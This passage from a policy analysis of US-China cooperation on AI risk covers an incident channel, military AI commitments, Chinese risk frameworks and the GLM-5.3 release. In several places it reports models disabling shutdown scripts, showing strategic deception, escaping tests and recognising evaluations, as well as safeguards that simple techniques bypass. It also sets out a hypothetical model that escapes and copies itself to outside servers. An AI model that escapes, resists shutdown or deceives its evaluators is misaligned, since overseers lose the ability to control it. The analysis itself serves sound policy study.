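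Both governments said they had agreed "to establish" the channel, which is a promise to create it. Bessent used the same wording on 10 November. Nobody has publicly reported an alert sent through the channel, a test of it or the appointment of anyone to run it, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

### Shenzhen and the missing November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". This was the most specific plan for cooperation on frontier AI that either government had described, but he presented it as an expectation rather than something China had agreed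 to.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not present this as a joint conclusion and quotes nothing from Trump on AI.

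Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump publicly warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI. The two positions are compatible, since governments could keep AI under human control through national laws or a bilateral agreement. But Trump's position rules out the international rules that China has proposed through the United Nations and through a new organization that China created.

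The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, an agreement Xinhua had not mentioned (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Beijing accepts that description, the commitment goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

Bessent gave more than one version of it in the same interview. In one, people must be involved in "any military decisions". In the others, AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming drones without waiting for an order would break the first version but probably not the others. Navies already use automatic defenses of roughly this kind because people react too slowly.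 "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who takes ten minutes to approve a hundred targets suggested by a computer is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

China's silence has several possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to a general principle that Bessent then made more precise. Beijing may think its sentence about human control also covers the military, or it may have wanted to avoid publishing a limit on its armed forces. Xinhua's summary is short and leaves out other things, so the omission does not show that Bessent was wrong. Until China confirms the agreement, though, other governments have only the US account of what China promised.

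It is also unclear whether officials held the dialogue round due in November, because no public source confirms it. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes described the round as still to come. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions it. Washington might count the leaders' conversation as the round, since Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue, but a conversation between the two presidents is a poor substitute for specialists comparing test methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

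### Unofficial dialogues

Some of the detailed discussion happens in unofficial meetings, which diplomats call Track 2. The best-documented dialogue is between the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. It began in October 2019, four years before the Bletchley summit, and had reached fourteen rounds by June 2026. The participants have also produced three reports on AI terminology, which are useful because the two governments can't agree on what to call the technology and have not defined an incident.

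These meetings let people test ideas before officials have to defend them. Xiao and colleagues report that experts in such dialogues have discussed loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. In the same collection, Sun suggests extending the nuclear principle to other powerful weapons systems, and starting that discussion in Track 2 because the terms are hard to define. The military agreement that Bessent reported five months later is broadly in line with Sun's suggestion, though there is no evidence that the suggestion led to it.

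Other go-betweens work closer to government, though none can make commitments on a government's behalf. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial AI dialogue, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals before the September talks, according to Laurie Chen's source. Officials and outside experts also met in Beijing in late August for a Track 1.5 dialogue, the term for talks that include both groups.

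### Talk, rules and verification

The record contains six commitments about AI risk that at least one of the two governments has described as agreed. A commitment to talk requires the governments to meet, study or inform each other. A rule sets what they may or may not do with AI. Verification would let one government check whether the other was complying.

| Date | Commitment | Type | Confirmed by |
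|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Identify and study shared risks (Bletchley) | Talk | Both |
| November 2023 | Hold government talks, which led to Geneva | Talk | Both |
| November 2024 | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Rule | Both |
| May and September 2026 | Hold an AI dialogue | Talk | Both |
| September 2026 | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Talk | Both |
| November 2026 | Keep people involved in military decisions made by AI | Rule | United States |

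Four of the six agreements listed are commitments to talk, and two are rules. None provides for verification. The incident channel would become a rule if the governments added a duty to report particular events. The list leaves out the vague promise made in Busan; the Carolina Principles, which discourage regulation; and the military memorandum, which is not about AI.

Both rules concern military uses of AI. Neither would stop a company in either country from training or releasing a model that resists shutdown or helps someone make a biological weapon. The two governments have so far agreed only to talk about the frontier risks that TC260 describes.

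Compliance with the rules would also be hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether software inside a command center recommends targets or selects them. Sun cites verification and the lack of trust as obstacles to further agreement on nuclear weapons, and expects more progress in civilian areas. One of those areas is model testing, where the two governments start with unequal access. American officials can download and test China's open models without permission, but Chinese officials can't do the same with the closed models of the leading American companies.

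## Whether the Chinese framing leaves more room for cooperation on frontier risk

Chinese leaders have talked about keeping AI under human control more steadily than American leaders have. Some people conclude that China's way of thinking about AI leaves more room for agreement on the gravest risks. Their argument has four premises:

1. Under China's security doctrine, AI itself can be the threat, and not only a rival who has it.
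2. China's top leaders hold this position and change it slowly.
3. They combine it with an open offer of cooperation.
4. The way a government frames a risk affects what it will do about it.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects much of the evidence for the argument. It is a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that believes superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. The memo gathers statements by Chinese officials and scientists, and traces China's willingness to cooperate to its 2017 AI plan. As the title suggests, MIRI chose encouraging statements. The memo omits the Chinese government's complaints about export controls and the government's view that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. It also mostly records what people have said and signed, which needs to be checked against what they have done.

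### AI itself as the threat

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, made one of the clearest Chinese statements about losing control of AI. He told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Three years later Xi called for measures to prevent loss of control, and TC260 described models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts.

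At least one warning in the memo is about rivalry between countries rather than AI itself. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang described "reckless competition among countries" as a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. He also said AI could turn out to be a Pandora's box, so he may have had both dangers in mind.

Scientists are blunter. Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (not the Zeng who studied securitization) told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and signed a 2023 call to pause the largest AI experiments. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three other prominent researchers, draws mostly on Chinese-language sources. Many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, which is a good reason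 to doubt that such remarks are meant for foreigners. Scientists avoid contradicting the Party, but they have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has not yet settled its view.

A more serious objection is that "human control" may mean the Party's control. The doctrine puts political security first, so officials could say a chatbot was out of control if it helped citizens organize a protest, even if it obeyed its engineers perfectly. The American and Chinese governments could agree on the phrase and only later discover that they meant different things by it.

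The two meanings of control coincide, though, in the failures that most worry safety researchers. A model that ignores a shutdown command is outside the Party's control as well as everyone else's, and a party that insists on commanding the army, the courts and the press has its own strong reasons to fear a machine that nobody controls. The meanings differ when a model does exactly what the state wants. Human control then does not protect the people the state is watching, which is a serious human rights problem but a different one from loss of control.

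The premise is true of China, but it distinguishes China from the United States less than it once did, because American officials have begun to say similar things. After the New York talks in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", as Sedensky reported. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), Bessent suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. China is not the threat in either case. The main difference is that Xi repeats the warning himself, while Trump has both dismissed it and partly accepted it.

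### A position that changes slowly

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and Xi used almost the same words at the White House nearly three years later. During that time the United States changed presidents, renamed its AI safety institute and dropped a worldwide chip rule it had just adopted.

A steady position is useful to a negotiator if it holds when keeping it requires sacrifices, and China's support for human control of AI has required few so far. China's binding AI rules still mostly concern political content, labels and registration, not dangerous capabilities, so the government could keep endorsing human control for decades without giving up much.

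The content rules are encouraging in one respect, because they show that the internet regulator can make companies submit their chatbots for approval before release. Adding a test for help with biological weapons would require a new standard and people competent to run it, but the approval procedure already exists. The American accord of September 2026 still depends on companies volunteering. China's leadership has not yet decided to add such a test, but the Party can act quickly once it has made a decision.

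The doctrine's slowness to change can also hinder cooperation. A proposal to let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories would probably cross two of Beijing's red lines, its political system and its right to development. If Xi refused it, his refusal could last as long as the rest of the doctrine, whereas an American president can quickly reverse a predecessor's refusal.

### The offer and its price

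Chinese officials often accompany their warnings with an offer to cooperate. Ding said in Davos that China was ready to discuss "robust rules" for AI with all countries under the United Nations. On 28 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing was ready to continue exchanges with Washington through the new dialogue and that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune. Trump's science adviser had already ruled out any drift toward global governance, so Washington has accepted direct talks but rejected the multilateral part of the offer.

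Beijing may also want access to chips in return for cooperation, since it complained about technology restrictions both in the 2023 Initiative and at the Geneva talks. If China refused to limit its own developers until export controls ended, its offer would be worth very little, because Washington shows no sign of ending them.

China has not demanded that the United States ease export controls in exchange for talks. The New York talks left out export controls, Stanciuc reported, and China still agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. Xi also called for coordination on AI safety three days after Washington restricted remote access to American chips.

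A binding limit on Chinese models would require the leadership to give up some of the development that its doctrine treats as a form of security. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for something in return, most obviously advanced chips.

### What Chinese laboratories have done

Xiao Qian, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, makes the best short case that framing matters. She argues that if governments treat every advance in AI as one country's gain and another's loss, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult when they need it most. This plausibly explains why a hostile framing does harm, but it does not show that a friendlier one leads anyone to test a model properly. The work of Chinese laboratories is better evidence for that.

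Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, have written a risk management framework for frontier models. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines mark early warnings that should lead to stronger safeguards. The second version, from July 2026, has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Officials could stretch "manipulation" to include dissent, but the other categories have no obvious connection with censorship.

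Shanghai AI Lab has also tested models against the thresholds. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas of risk and found that no recent model had crossed a red line. Most models were also below the yellow lines for copying themselves and for strategic deception, but certain reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were above them. The 2026 edition uses harder cyberattack scenarios, examines how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tests countermeasures. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Yi Zeng's institute in Beijing, is another set of tests for frontier risks.

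Companies have a more mixed record. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced its GLM-5.3 model but held back the weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that the model had become better at finding security flaws than Z.ai had planned. On one test of exploiting such flaws, it scored 54.4, up from the previous version's 24.4. A Concordia researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Selected security partners tried the model first, and Z.ai put the weights online on 28 August.

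The two-week delay was short and does not seem to have solved the problem. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding fits TC260's warning that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards.

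Z.ai and Concordia took up this weakness in November. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced team could get it to do after removing its safeguards. For example, a model could be capable of giving real help to someone making a pathogen, but refuse to. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can also watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Once people can download the model, the company can do neither, and someone may train away the refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers treat open models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones, and suspend or postpone a model's release if it crosses a red line.

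They offer GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. By their own standard the example is doubtful, since a delay helps only if the safeguards last or defenders fix enough flaws in the meantime. They also leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The omission is defensible, and the Shanghai framework covers loss of control, but a developer who learned after release that an open model resisted shutdown could not recall it.

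The China AI Safety and Development Association might be expected to connect this work with foreign governments. Its leaders include Yao, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and it describes AI governance as "vital to the future of humanity". MIRI quotes that statement but does not mention any model the association has tested or any incident it has investigated. Yao and Xue, along with the heads of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other foreign scientists on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a list of shared research priorities. The committee members took part as individuals, not as representatives of their institutions.

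Sheehan and Singer found in 2025 that China was behind the United States in testing for frontier risk. By late 2026 Chinese researchers were publishing tests for many of the same dangers, so the gap in methods appears to have narrowed. A larger gap remains in independent government testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities on 17 September, less than three weeks after the weights were released. In both countries, however, developers still largely decide what to do about a bad result.

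It is hard to credit Beijing's framing with much of this progress, because two state-backed institutions working under the same doctrine have very different records on safety research. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 call for a pause and has said that spending on risk should match enthusiasm for development. Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and ability should advance at the same rate. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Zhou's laboratory does much of China's best work on testing for dangerous abilities, while Huang's academy has produced little safety research. Z.ai's staged release also looks a lot like an American precedent, since Anthropic had limited its Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders that spring for the same reason.

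### What the American framing offers

American officials think about AI mainly in terms of weapons, hackers and the rivalry with China. Much of the agenda for the talks so far has come from this view, though it looks like a poor basis for cooperation. Scientists in two countries can compare results on whether a model helps an untrained person grow a dangerous virus, while degrees of "human control" would be much harder to compare. Both governments also want to keep models that could help with biological or cyber attacks away from terrorist groups, whether or not they trust each other.

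This way of thinking strongly influenced the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which concerns one kind of weapon and one decision. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, describes a similarly practical US Defense Department directive. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. China's position, as Qi summarizes it, is that major powers should be prudent and keep military AI safe and controllable. The two positions have similar aims, but an inspector could more easily check whether a review took place than whether a government had been prudent.

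A laboratory that tested only for familiar threats, such as help with weapons, might miss a model that hides its abilities from its evaluators. Bessent's mention of uncontrollable agents suggests that Washington is starting to address less familiar threats, though it has announced no shared test for such agents.

The rivalry between the US and China is a firmer limit on cooperation. Sedensky reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks this would help China catch up. A safety measure that delays American companies by six months therefore faces this objection even if it works. China's doctrine on development provides almost the same objection, so the two framings are closer on this point than their language suggests.

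### An invented escape

Secrecy is the last reason to doubt that framing changes behavior. China's Ministry of State Security treats leaked AI secrets as an espionage matter. A researcher who sends a foreign colleague the records of a failed safety test may consider this science, but can't be sure the ministry will agree. Chinese laboratories do publish test results, but publishing a planned report on general risks is very different from promptly disclosing an accident.

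Suppose engineers in Hangzhou are testing an unreleased model on computers that should have no connection to the internet. The model finds a flaw in the testing software, gets out, and copies itself to rented servers in Guangdong and Ohio. The engineers notice nine hours later and delete the copies they can find, but they aren't sure they have found them all. Parts of this have already happened. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers revealed cases that summer in which agents had escaped from tests and hacked into outside systems.

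The laboratory tells its regulator, and the news reaches the National Security Commission. Officials there could find several reasons in the doctrine to warn Washington:

- Common security means that China should not protect itself by leaving Americans exposed.
- People's security points the same way, because a surviving copy could attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one, and the company that owns the servers in Ohio could help find it.
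- The national interest includes avoiding a conflict. If the model broke into an American power grid, Washington might take it for a Chinese attack.

The same officials could also find reasons to say nothing:

- Political security comes first, and it would embarrass the Party to admit that a Chinese machine had escaped after Xi promised that AI would stay under control.
- Development is also security. American officials might use the incident to justify tighter chip controls, and foreign customers might lose confidence in Chinese models.
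- The Party has absolute leadership over security work, so the engineers who understand the problem could not simply call their American counterparts.

Because political security ranks highest, Beijing would be inclined to stay silent. But silence is also dangerous for the Party if the Americans discover the copy themselves, so its presence on a server in Ohio would probably influence Beijing's decision more than any principle. If American investigators were likely to trace the model back to Hangzhou, an early warning would do Beijing little harm and would help show that it had not launched an attack. If every copy had stayed in Guangdong, Beijing would probably keep quiet, even though laboratories in other countries might be using the same faulty software.

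If the laboratory were in San Francisco instead, with the stray copies in Ohio and Shenzhen, American officials would have no ruling party to protect in the Chinese sense. Bessent has supported prompt warnings, and in The Straits Times he says the dialogue is meant partly to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The incident would also be hard to keep secret, since employees, outside researchers or reporters could reveal it.

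The strongest reason for the United States to stay silent is its technological lead. A copy of a closed model in Shenzhen would be worth a great deal to a Chinese competitor. To give Beijing a useful warning, Washington would have to say where the copy was, and Chinese officials could then seize the server and keep the model. The model's developer might also fear lawsuits, and the White House might fear critics in Congress. American officials would be tempted to send a vague warning or to wait until somebody had deleted the copy. In the first case, Beijing would have less to lose if the company in Hangzhou had planned to publish its weights anyway.

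The American public would probably learn about the San Francisco escape sooner than the Chinese public would learn about the one in Hangzhou, but this has more to do with a free press than with how either government frames AI. Earlier public disclosure also wouldn't mean that the incident channel worked, because Beijing might learn of the escape from a newspaper and, as with the Hugging Face attack, weeks late.

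A fixed duty to report would help in both countries. The governments could agree, for example, to send a notice within 24 hours whenever a model accesses an outside computer without permission. The first notice could describe the signs of an intrusion and leave out the model's location and design. An official in Beijing could then say he was following a rule the leadership had approved, and would not have to make a dangerous political judgment of his own.

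### Room to talk, to set a rule and to verify it

The Chinese framing leaves somewhat more room for talks. An official in Beijing who wants to discuss loss of control can quote Xi, whose words will probably still be safe to quote next year. An American official has to show that discussing the subject will not lead to global governance or slow American companies down, and can't be sure the president's position will stay the same even for a week. The advantage is modest, though, because Washington proposed the incident mechanism and most of the publicly known specific topics.

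Neither framing has a clear advantage for setting rules. American officials are better at naming particular dangers, while Chinese regulators already have a procedure for approving chatbots. A sensible early rule would forbid the release of any model that gives substantial help with making biological weapons. The Shanghai framework has a red line for biological risk, and American government testers look for similar dangers. Sun Chenghao, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, wants the two countries to promote common ways of classifying and assessing AI risks, which could help them agree on what counts as substantial help.

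Such a rule would probably restrict Chinese companies more, because they publish the weights of many of their best models, and Tse and colleagues argue that open models need stricter thresholds. Xi has also presented open-source AI as a benefit to the developing world, so he would have to accept limits on something he has promoted abroad. A rule that slowed the training of the most powerful models would first affect the American companies in the lead. Each government is therefore likely to prefer the rule that restricts the other more, and Beijing could then renew its request for chips.

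Both framings leave very little room for verification. Foreign inspectors in a Chinese laboratory would challenge the Party's leadership over security, and American companies would be reluctant to open their best models to Chinese officials. American testers can already check open Chinese models such as GLM-5.3, but this access comes from Chinese companies' business strategy, not the principle of common security. Such testing also comes too late to reveal an accident like the one in Hangzhou, which happened before release. Any result is even less reliable when models recognize tests, a problem Tse and colleagues also raise.

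Each country could realistically start by running the same agreed tests on its own models and publishing the results. American testers could then repeat the Chinese tests on any Chinese model with open weights. Chinese testers would have to trust many of the American results, unless the US government persuaded American companies to give the testers some controlled access.
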